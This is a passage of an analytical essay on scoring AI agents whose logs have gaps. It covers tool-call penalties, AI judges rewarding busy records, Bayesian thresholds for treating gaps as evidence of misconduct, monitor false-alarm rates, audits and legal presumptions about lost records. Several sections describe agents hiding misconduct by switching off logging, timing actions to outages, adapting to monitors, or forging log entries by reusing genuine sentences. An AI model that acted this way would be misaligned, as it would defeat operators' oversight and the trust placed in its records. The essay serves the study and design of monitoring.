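| Qwen2.5-7B, factual questions | 1.70 → 0.99 | 39.9% → 44.4% |
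| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 2024 competition maths | 2.1 → 0.7 | 36.7% → 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 2024 competition maths | 2.2 → 1.1 | 23.3% → 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, GAIA | 10.66 → 5.57 | 51.3% → 52.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, GAIA | 8.27 → 4.14 | 27.5% → 28.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, questions that combine two facts | 3.09 → 1.51 | 66.0% → 52.0% |

The GAIA rows roughly compare call counts for work of equal value. After training, each model answered about as many questions correctly as before with about half the calls, so an operator who counted calls would have rated it about half as highly for equally good results. But fewer calls can also mean worse results. The questions in the last row leave few calls to spare, and the smallest model lost 14 points of accuracy on them when it cut back.

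Most of the calls that disappeared were probably waste, not work replaced by reasoning that the logs miss. Wang, Qian and colleagues found that the model's responses also became shorter, and with Ye and colleagues' own method, token counts fell along with calls. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence that call counts overrate busy agents than that they underrate silent reasoning. Penalising each call could also make logs less informative, since an agent with a shell could reduce its count by putting ten commands into one script.

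Later methods try to avoid the loss of accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026) varies the pressure to make fewer calls according to the difficulty of the question. On the 2024 maths competition, its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points while the number of calls fell by 44.4%. The competition has only 30 questions, so the gain amounts to two more correct answers. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) penalises only the calls that an AI judge considers unnecessary. It points out that rewarding only the final answer leaves needless calls unpunished, so this kind of grading does not discourage padding.

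### Penalties that developers add on purpose

If fewer calls always earn more, an agent may stop using tools altogether. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that this can happen when developers impose strong penalties early in training. Ye and colleagues saw it in their largest model, which fell to 0.01 calls per attempt after about 300 steps of training with Wang, Qian and colleagues' reward. (The table uses a version from before the collapse.)

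Some developers mark down correct answers that involve no visible step. *S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that reasons about scientific images. At first, an answer with no tool calls got full marks for tool use, and the model learned never to call a tool. The developers changed the rule so that an answer with no calls scores zero for tool use, one call gets full marks, and further calls get less. They also added a bonus for using any tool. The model went back to using tools, but a correct answer that needed no tool now scores lower than one with a single call.

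Ye and colleagues' own reward contains a milder penalty of this kind. Before training, an AI judge estimates how many calls each task needs and lists the evidence the agent should find. A correct answer earns

$$1 + 0.5\tanh(1-u),$$

where $u$ is the number of calls divided by the estimate, plus the share of the listed evidence that the agent did not find. (The formula is for an agent with no instruction about effort, and it counts a repeated call twice.) Suppose a task needs four calls. An agent that finds all the evidence in two has $u = 0.5$ and earns about 1.23. An agent that gives the same answer from memory has found none of the evidence, so $u = 1$ and it earns 1, the same as an agent that used all four calls.

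The formula penalises legitimate unobserved work if the developer cares only about the answer, but it is fair if the developer also values evidence, because an agent that answered from memory has then delivered less. Developers can avoid the problem when they know which tasks need no tools. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives full marks on such tasks to agents that make no tool calls and zero to agents that make any.

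### AI judges and busy records

These formulas favour activity explicitly, but an AI judge may favour it without being told to. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to choose the better of two runs of the same task. The judges saw the agents' thoughts as well as their actions. In 275 of the pairs, the available tools were mostly irrelevant or the right tool was missing. The researchers report that judges in these cases often marked down efficient, direct answers and rewarded unnecessary tool calls, a pattern they call "effort bias".

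This is the most direct evidence that evaluators penalise less visible work, but the researchers only describe the pattern in the judges' mistakes and do not say how often it occurred. The judges chose the better run in 50% to 76% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Those figures do not measure effort bias, because many of the worse runs had other faults, such as claiming to have used a tool that the agent never called. Length probably does not explain the pattern, since the better and worse runs averaged almost the same number of tokens (1,363 and 1,358).

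The same judges tended to reward agents for retrying after an error, even when the agent repeated exactly the call that had failed. Wang, Hu and colleagues' benchmark treats these blind retries as a fault. Advani similarly found that AI judges took longer sequences of actions as a sign of success, and in both cases the judges gave credit for activity that achieved nothing.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) measured a related bias in ordinary text by adding repeated sentences to a good answer and asking a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to choose between the two versions. The model chose the padded version in only 3 of 40 English comparisons and 10 of 40 Hindi ones. It therefore usually avoided the padded answer, at least when it could see both versions, but an operator who scores one log at a time gives the judge no such comparison.

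KC also designed a version for agents, which alters a correct run by adding redundant steps or removing one, among other changes, but reports no results from it. This version would need a different scoring rule to detect whether a judge penalises work missing from the log. The current rule counts the original run as better in every pair, so a judge that always marks down the record with a missing step would get those pairs right, even if the agent did the work and the log left it out.

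### Monitored workers

Researchers who study the monitoring of human workers mostly examine its effects on people, and seldom check whether the resulting scores are accurate. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) found that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with any increase in performance, and that workers had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Another meta-analysis, *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), covers counterproductive behaviour at work as well as the outcomes in its title.

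Neither kind of result measures how often software undercounts the work of someone like Kraemer, who did sums on paper. But Ravid and colleagues' finding weakens the argument that inaccurate scores are acceptable because they make people work harder. The findings on workers' attitudes don't apply to AI agents, whose behaviour depends on training and instructions rather than on how they feel about an employer.

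The effort people put into looking busy is a closer parallel. The figure of 67 extra minutes a day comes from a survey of 2,000 knowledge workers, which Thier (2022) describes in *Elon Musk says remote workers are just pretending to work*. In the survey, 54% felt pressure to show that they were online, for example by answering messages or commenting on documents. Only 25% said they were highly productive during the extra time.

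Qatalog and GitLab, which produced the survey, sell software for teams that work online, so they had a commercial interest in the subject. The workers estimated their own time, and the survey covered pressure from colleagues and managers in general, not only from scoring software. The survey is reasonable evidence that many people spend time making their work visible, which resembles what Lang and colleagues call overjustification, but the exact number deserves little weight.

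### The missing test

No published study appears to have held the result and the permissions fixed, changed only what the log shows, and measured the change in the score. The experiment would not be difficult:

1. Researchers collect 200 successful bug fixes with a complete recording of each run. They confirm that every fix works and that the agent had permission for everything it did.
2. They make several logs from each recording. One shows every step. In the others they hide the reasoning, present ten commands as one script, leave out a sub-agent's log, or add harmless repeated commands.
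3. They give each log to the evaluator separately, together with the same proof that the fix works. The evaluator never sees two versions of one run side by side.
4. For each run, they subtract the score for the thinner log from the score for the full one, and then average the differences.

With $N$ runs, the estimated penalty is

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(S_i^{\text{full}} - S_i^{\text{thin}}\right).$$

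Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10 and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 200 runs, the standard error is $2/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.14$, so an average penalty of half a point would be easy to distinguish from chance. Scoring the full log twice would show how much the evaluator's scores vary for the same log.

The thinner logs have to be ones a real system could produce. If researchers delete lines at random, as in the simplest version of the test, a log may show an agent editing a file with no record of opening it. An evaluator would reasonably find that suspicious, so the drop in the score would overstate the penalty for ordinary gaps.

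Without proof that the fix works, an evaluator may give a thin log a lower score because the fix seems less likely to work. Researchers could therefore run the experiment both with and without the proof. If the penalty disappeared when the evaluator saw the proof, operators could solve much of the problem by showing evaluators the test results. If the penalty remained, the evaluator would be marking down the lack of activity itself. A further version could include a note explaining that the provider withholds the model's reasoning or that a build server keeps its own log.

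*trajectory-judge* (2026) already has some of the parts needed to measure this. It tests AI judges on records of tool use in which the researchers planted the faults themselves, so they know that any flag on a clean record is a mistake. They could remove some entries from the clean records and count the additional false alarms.

To find out whether the penalty changes agents' behaviour, a developer would need to train two copies of the same model, one on scores from the ordinary logs and one on scores from the complete recordings. If both copies solved the same number of tasks but the first learned to make more calls that do nothing, the difference in scoring would be the likely cause.

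## How much a gap in the log should count against an agent

Even an evaluator with no bias towards busy agents has to decide how suspicious to be of a gap in the log. Some gaps hide misconduct, so ignoring them all would be a mistake. The right level of suspicion depends on how common misconduct is and on how often honest and dishonest runs each leave gaps.

### From a gap to a probability

In an illustrative example, an operator runs 10,000 tasks, and agents misbehave in 2% of them. A monitor flags every run whose log has a gap of five minutes or more. Such gaps occur in 60% of the runs with misbehavior and 30% of the rest.

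| | Gap | No gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest runs | 2,940 | 6,860 | 9,800 |
| Runs with misconduct | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| All runs | 3,060 | 6,940 | 10,000 |

If $M$ stands for misconduct and $G$ for a gap, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(M\mid G)=\frac{0.02\times 0.6}{0.02\times 0.6+0.98\times 0.3}=\frac{120}{3{,}060}\approx 3.9\%.$$

A gap in the log roughly doubles the probability of misconduct, because dishonest runs leave gaps twice as often as honest ones. But about 96% of the flagged runs are honest. If both kinds of run left gaps equally often, a gap would not be evidence of misconduct.

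That 96% is easy to confuse with the monitor's false alarm rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors built on language models, defines the false alarm rate as the share of benign behaviour that a monitor flags, which is 30% here. Only about 4% of the flags are right, but an operator who hears "30% false alarms" may conclude that 70% are.

The monitor also flags some honest agents more often than others. If one honest agent leaves gaps in 30% of its runs and another in 5%, the monitor flags the first six times as often. An operator who deducts a point per flag would rank the second agent far higher, even though both are honest. A gap should count for less against the agent that often leaves them. If misconduct produces gaps 60% of the time in both agents, a gap raises the probability of misconduct to 3.9% for the first agent and to about 20% for the second.

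Differences of this kind can come from the harness, the software around the agent. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 365 unaltered records of agent runs with a separate log kept outside the harness. They found 33 records that would mislead a reader, nearly all from one harness, SWE-agent. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked calls the model had made. An agent running in SWE-agent would therefore look more evasive than the same agent running elsewhere.

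Tests by Dai and colleagues give an operator no reason to rely on a reader's sense that something is missing from a log. They had two language models classify records as faithful or unfaithful accounts of their runs. One model classified 7 of 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. The other classified 8 of 14 incomplete records as unfaithful and 11 of 14 honest ones, so its "unfaithful" label was, if anything, slight evidence of honesty. The samples are tiny, and chance could explain either difference.

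### When a small probability is enough

Whether 3.9% is high enough to act on depends on what the operator would do and what each mistake would cost. Let $p$ be the probability of misconduct, $C_F$ the cost of acting against an honest run (a false alarm) and $C_M$ the cost of leaving a bad run alone (a miss). Acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss exceeds that of a false alarm:

$$p\,C_M>(1-p)\,C_F,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

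Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version in which correct decisions may also have costs.

Suppose that a missed case costs $1,000 and a second look at a flagged run costs $10 of a reviewer's time. The second look is worthwhile if the chance that the run is a real case is above about 1%, and here that chance is 3.9%. Reviewing all 3,060 flagged runs would cost $30,600 and could prevent $120,000 of harm.

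Suppose instead that the operator penalises the agent, and that a wrong penalty costs $200 because it discards good work and teaches the agent to make empty tool calls. A miss costs only five times as much, so the threshold rises to about 17%, and the same gap doesn't justify a penalty. Penalising every flagged run would cost $588,000 in wrong penalties to prevent the same $120,000 of harm.

Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction even though it is probably legitimate, because the loss from fraud grows with the size of the transaction. Similarly, a gap in the log may justify checking an agent that can read customers' passwords but not one that corrects spelling in a manual.

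He also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A second look takes the reviewer's time whether or not the agent was honest, and it prevents harm only if the reviewer finds the problem. If the look costs $c$, a missed case costs $L$ and the reviewer finds a share $d$ of real cases, the look is worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{c}{dL}.$$

With a perfect reviewer, the threshold in the example is exactly 1%. Even runs without a gap have a 1.2% probability of misconduct, so the operator should review every run, whether or not it has a gap. The gap changes the decision only if missing misconduct is between about 26 and 87 times as bad as having to review a run. An operator could spend a long time refining an alarm for gaps that seldom affects what they do.

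### A deployed monitor and its false alarms

Operators publish little about false alarms, and some of the best figures come from a monitor that checks actions rather than gaps in the log. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces the user's approval of risky commands. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's text, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to judge the script's contents, which removes one common kind of gap.

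The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, told to err towards blocking, flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check then reasons about the flagged actions, which reduces the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. Anthropic measured these rates on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second stage also raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its authority, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

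Even with a 0.4% false alarm rate, most of the actions a monitor blocks can be harmless. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the monitor would block about 83 dangerous actions and 400 harmless ones in every 100,000. Anthropic can tolerate this because a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. The agent learns why the monitor blocked the command and looks for a safer way, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The same rate would be much harder to defend if each block lowered the agent's score.

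In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. When one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", for example, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A better record of the agent's steps would not have prevented these misses.

Human reviewers did much worse in a later experiment. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each received one planted dangerous command among the ordinary approval requests. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

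Those rates affect whether a second look is worthwhile. If a reviewer found only 13.6% of real cases, the threshold in the example would rise from 1% to 7.4%, and a gap would no longer justify a second look. If the reviewer found 89%, the threshold would be 1.1%. Someone examining a flagged run should do better than a tester interrupted during other work, but an operator who sends 3,060 gaps to one tired person may get little from the review.

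### Estimating the rates

The 30% and 60% in the example are invented, and a real operator would have to measure them. The most direct way is to record a sample of runs in full and count how often the honest and dishonest ones leave a gap in the ordinary log.

Misconduct is rare, so the second rate will be imprecise. A thousand recorded runs would contain about 20 bad ones, and if 12 of those had gaps, the true rate could lie anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The operator could collect more cases by building a test in which half the runs involve misconduct. But in such a test 67% of the runs with gaps would be bad, a figure that applies only where misconduct is that common. Elkan's method for moving a probability $p$ from a population with base rate $b$ to one with base rate $b'$ amounts to

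$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

With $b=50\%$ and $b'=2\%$, the odds fall from 2 to 2/49, which is again a probability of 3.9%. The correction assumes that the two populations differ only in their rate of misconduct. An agent that cheats in a staged test may leave different gaps from one that cheats in ordinary work.

False alarm rates also change with the kind of work. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports on a guardrail that compares texts for similarity. Its threshold produced no false alarms in 192 legitimate cases during calibration, but on new legitimate tasks in new formats it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's. Those rates are too high to be explained by bad luck in the calibration sample. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports a better result for a monitor of agents that plan machine maintenance. When the calibration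 data came from the same kinds of machine as the later use, the monitor escalated 2.1% to 3.4% of readings from healthy machines, under its 5% target. An operator should therefore measure gap rates again whenever the kind of work changes.

Anthropic's figures also may not hold in other settings. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test on 128 scenarios, many of them deliberately ambiguous, in which auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions (against Anthropic's 17%) and blocked 19.8% of harmless ones (against 0.4%). These differences are too large to ignore, even though the account is second-hand and the misses include actions that never reached the classifier because Claude Code allows ordinary file edits automatically.

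#### Recording and replay

Full recording need not slow agents down much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it, which typically took 8.3 milliseconds. The system also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The paper points out that even if a log covers every phase that took place, a reader may not be able to tell whether the agent skipped a missing phase or the log failed to record it. Markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but the paper considers the problem open.

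Dai and colleagues' separate log gave better evidence about a gap than any reader did. It records the traffic between the harness and the model, along with the processes that start and the files that change. Comparing it with the harness's record exposed 64 of 66 planted alterations. The check for invented or rewritten entries wrongly flagged none of 84 clean records. The check for missing entries found real omissions in 15 of them, all caused by calls that SWE-agent dropped. The separate log could therefore show that something was missing, but an operator would still have to find out why before blaming the agent.

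There are good reasons not to record everything. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs can expose credentials and private records to people who don't need them, and recommends a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. *Chronicle* (2026) presents a tool that removes sensitive values before saving a recording. But if those values include the address an agent sent a file to, removing them creates a gap in the log.

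An operator who lacks a full recording may try to replay the run in one of two ways. The main replay mode in *PACE* (2026) reconstructs what happened by feeding the model's stored outputs back through the system and checking that every later decision matches. A "live" replay queries the model again, which *NovaFabric* (2026) calls "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

Live replay is still useful for estimating how often a gap occurs. If an agent leaves a seven-minute gap on the same task in 18 of 20 fully recorded reruns, and spends each gap reasoning about the bug, the original gap looks ordinary. But to reconstruct the original run, the operator needs its records in a usable order. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), an auditing model could replay the decisions in all 44 runs of a financial agent when the saved files were organised by stage and linked. It could replay none when the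 same files lacked that organisation or when it had only the final files.

#### Random audits

A cheaper method is to record every run in full but read only a random sample. Suppose 20 of an operator's gaps hide misconduct and the operator audits 10% of all gaps. If each audit reliably finds the misconduct, the chance of missing all 20 is

$$(1-0.1)^{20}\approx 12\%.$$

Auditing 14% of gaps would bring this down to about 5%. These audits would probably reveal that a problem exists, but they would miss most individual cases.

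They can also estimate how often a gap hides misconduct. In the larger example, a 10% audit covers 306 gaps and would typically find 12 bad ones, so the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. That whole range lies above the 1% threshold for a look and below the 17% threshold for a penalty, so the operator can already tell that a gap justifies a look but not a penalty.

The operator should also audit some runs without gaps. If auditors check only runs with gaps and find misconduct in 4% of them, they cannot tell whether gaps are a warning sign or whether agents misbehave in 4% of all runs. The operator should choose which runs to audit after they have finished, so that an agent can't behave well only when it expects an audit.

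#### Models with hidden states

Counting gaps gives a five-minute gap the same weight as a fifty-minute one. Treating each silent minute as independent evidence is worse, because an agent that is reasoning now will probably still be reasoning a minute later. If each minute doubled the odds of misconduct, Agent B's seven minutes of reasoning would raise the probability from 2% to 72%.

A hidden-state model assumes that the agent is always in some state the log doesn't show, such as reasoning, waiting for a build or copying files it shouldn't. Each state has one probability of producing a log entry and others of changing to each of the other states. A program uses these probabilities and the timing of the entries to calculate how likely each state is.

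Suppose the start of a silence doubles the odds of misconduct, as before, and an honest silence has a 90% chance of lasting another minute. If a dishonest silence has the same chance, the later minutes add nothing and the probability stays at 3.9%. If the dishonest silence has a 95% chance, the evidence after seven minutes is

$$2\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^{6}\approx 2.8,$$

which raises the probability only to 5.3%. The operator still needs fully recorded runs to estimate these chances. Without them, a program might find that silences fall into two groups, short and long, but it could not tell which group was reasoning and which was theft.

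### Gaps that depend on what they hide

All of these estimates depend on why the records are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations:

- **Missing completely at random.** A logging server drops one batch in 50, whatever the agent is doing. The surviving logs are a fair sample of all of them.
- **Missing at random.** Losses depend on something the operator can see. For example, long runs lose more entries, but among runs of the same length the losses have nothing to do with the agent's conduct.
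- **Missing not at random.** The chance of a gap depends on the unrecorded activity itself, even among runs that otherwise look alike, as when an agent avoids logging the command that copies a password file.

An operator can correct for the second situation by weighting. In the invented figures below, logs survive for 90% of short runs and 50% of long ones.

| Runs | Total | Complete logs | Misconduct found | Estimate for all runs |
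|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,000 | 900 | 9 | 10 |
| Long | 1,000 | 500 | 20 | 40 |

Dividing the 29 cases by the 1,400 complete logs gives 2.1%. That is too low, because long runs have more misconduct and their logs are less likely to survive. Weighting each length group by its true size gives 50 cases in 2,000 runs, or 2.5%.

But suppose agents broke some of the logs to hide what they did, and 60 of the 500 incomplete long runs involved misconduct instead of 20. The true rate would be 4.5%, but the complete logs would be the same, so no calculation on them alone could reveal the difference. From those logs, the operator can conclude only that the rate is between 1.5%, if none of the incomplete runs involved misconduct, and 31.5%, if all of them did. To narrow that range, the operator needs evidence from the incomplete runs, which a random audit can supply if a separate recorder was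 running.

An agent that chooses what to log can also change how often it leaves gaps after the operator has measured the rate. If dishonest agents learn that the monitor reviews gaps, they may spread their misconduct across ordinary-looking steps. If they leave gaps in 30% of bad runs, the same rate as in honest agents' runs, a gap doesn't help distinguish the two. If they cut that to 5%, a gap becomes evidence of honesty, and the probability of misconduct in a flagged run falls to 0.3%. The monitor would then review almost only agents with legitimate unobserved work.

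Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules of their check and asked it to add false entries to records without being detected. Newly written text failed in all 65 attempts, but the model found that it could reuse a genuine sentence from the same record, which worked all 35 times. After a one-line repair, the check caught all 50 attempts in the next round. The researchers could fix the weakness because they knew which entries were false. An operator who relies on last month's gap rates may not notice that agents have adapted.

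### Who should bear the burden of proof

Some gaps will remain unexplained after every practical check, so the operator needs a default way to treat them. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes judging a claim about an agent's conduct as supported, contradicted or undecidable. In his invented example, a firm's policy requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment before it is sent. The approval server has no record of approval for one email, and its log for that period is complete, so the claim that the agent always followed the policy is contradicted. A second email also has no recorded approval, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its data. Zhao calls that case undecidable and treats the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

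That correctly describes what the firm knows, but a scoring system still has to give the second email a number. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty, and whoever caused the gap is a reasonable place to start.

#### When the operator's logging failed

If the operator's own system lost the records, the operator could presume that the agent behaved normally and leave its score unchanged. There is precedent in *Mt. Clemens*, which placed part of the risk of poor records on the employer who had to keep them. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies a similar principle to lost electronic evidence. The committee that drafted the rule's 2015 version reasoned that information lost through negligence "may have been favorable to either party" (quoted in Utah Courts, *URCP Jan 25 Agenda*, 2017). A failure unrelated to the agent's conduct is equally likely in honest and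 dishonest runs, so the probability of misconduct in the earlier example stays at 2%.

The presumption would protect agents from faults like SWE-agent's dropped calls. It would also give the operator a reason to repair the logging.

The best objection to presuming that an agent behaved properly during an outage it didn't cause is that misconduct does the same harm whoever broke the log. An agent could copy customers' passwords during an outage, and the customers would be no safer because the operator caused the outage. An agent that can detect outages might even wait for one before misbehaving, which would make the gap relevant to its conduct. This is a strong argument for investigating, changing passwords or suspending the agent's access until someone has checked, but a much weaker one for lowering its score, which protects no customer. Still, the presumption is safe only if agents can't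 cause outages or tell when one is happening.

The operator may have to act on a gap even if nobody suspects the agent. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) describes an agent that reserves capacity in another company's network and then changes its plan. If no record shows whether the agent released the old reservation, the operator has to find out before continuing. That check is part of running the system safely, and it doesn't have to affect the agent's score.

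#### When the agent controlled the gap

The opposite presumption would apply when the agent caused the gap, for example by switching off logging before it ran a command. Honest agents rarely have a reason to do this, so it is much stronger evidence of misconduct than a pause. If it happened in 0.1% of honest runs and 10% of dishonest ones, seeing it would raise the probability of misconduct from 2% to 67%. By default, Anthropic's auto mode blocks attempts to disable logging, so no one has to interpret the gap afterwards.

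The objection to a broad presumption is that an agent controls nearly every gap in some sense. Agent B chose to reason for seven minutes, and another agent may put ten commands into one script because that is faster. Both would have to prove that they did nothing wrong, often without access to the evidence. B cannot produce reasoning that the provider withholds, and training agents under this rule would encourage them to overjustify their actions.

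Rule 37(e), a court rule on lost electronic information, suggests a narrower test. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the legal journal Judicature, a court may presume that the lost information was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of its use. The rule applies only if that party had a duty to preserve the information and failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and if nobody can restore or replace it.

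The test can be hard to meet. In a case described in eDiscovery Today's *Culpable State of Mind* (2025), Richard Hoffer sued the city of Yonkers, New York, claiming that police had used a taser on him twice while he was incapacitated. The taser's log showed two uses, but the video of the first was missing, reportedly because it was overwritten. The trial judge found too little evidence of intent and refused to tell the jury that it could infer the video was unfavourable. On appeal, the Second Circuit held that the judge or jury must find intent more likely than not. In the illustrative figures, raising the probability that an agent was dishonest from 2% to that level would take evidence at least 49 times as common in dishonest runs as in honest ones, and an ordinary gap is only twice as common.

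An operator could adapt the test by presuming misconduct only when the agent was clearly instructed to keep a record, had a working way to do it, and took a deliberate step to avoid it. Intent is harder to establish for a model than for a police officer, so an operator may have to infer it from the step itself. Switching off the log would usually count as a deliberate step, but writing a long script would not unless the instructions required separate commands.

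Courts also have remedies between ignoring a loss and assuming the worst. *Amended Rule 37(e)* quotes the committee's advice to use a broad range of measures to cure the harm from a negligent loss, and to keep the most severe ones for intentional loss. In *Tittel v City of New York*, a 2025 case about a missing video, a New York state appeals court upheld an instruction that let the jury draw an inference against the city. It also barred the city from giving evidence about what the video had shown.

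The rule barring evidence also works well for agents. If an agent was supposed to record which of 80 files it reviewed and didn't, the operator can reject the agent's own account of the review, give no credit for it, and have the work repeated, without penalizing the agent further.

Agent B's pause fits neither presumption, because the operator's logging worked, B concealed nothing, and the provider withheld the reasoning. *Rule 37(e)* notes that a party with a contractual right to obtain records held by someone else can be responsible for them. By analogy, an operator whose contract allows it to have the provider examine the reasoning should ask for that before counting the gap against B. An operator without such a right can rely only on the rates. If honest agents of B's kind often reason for seven minutes, the pause should hardly change B's score.
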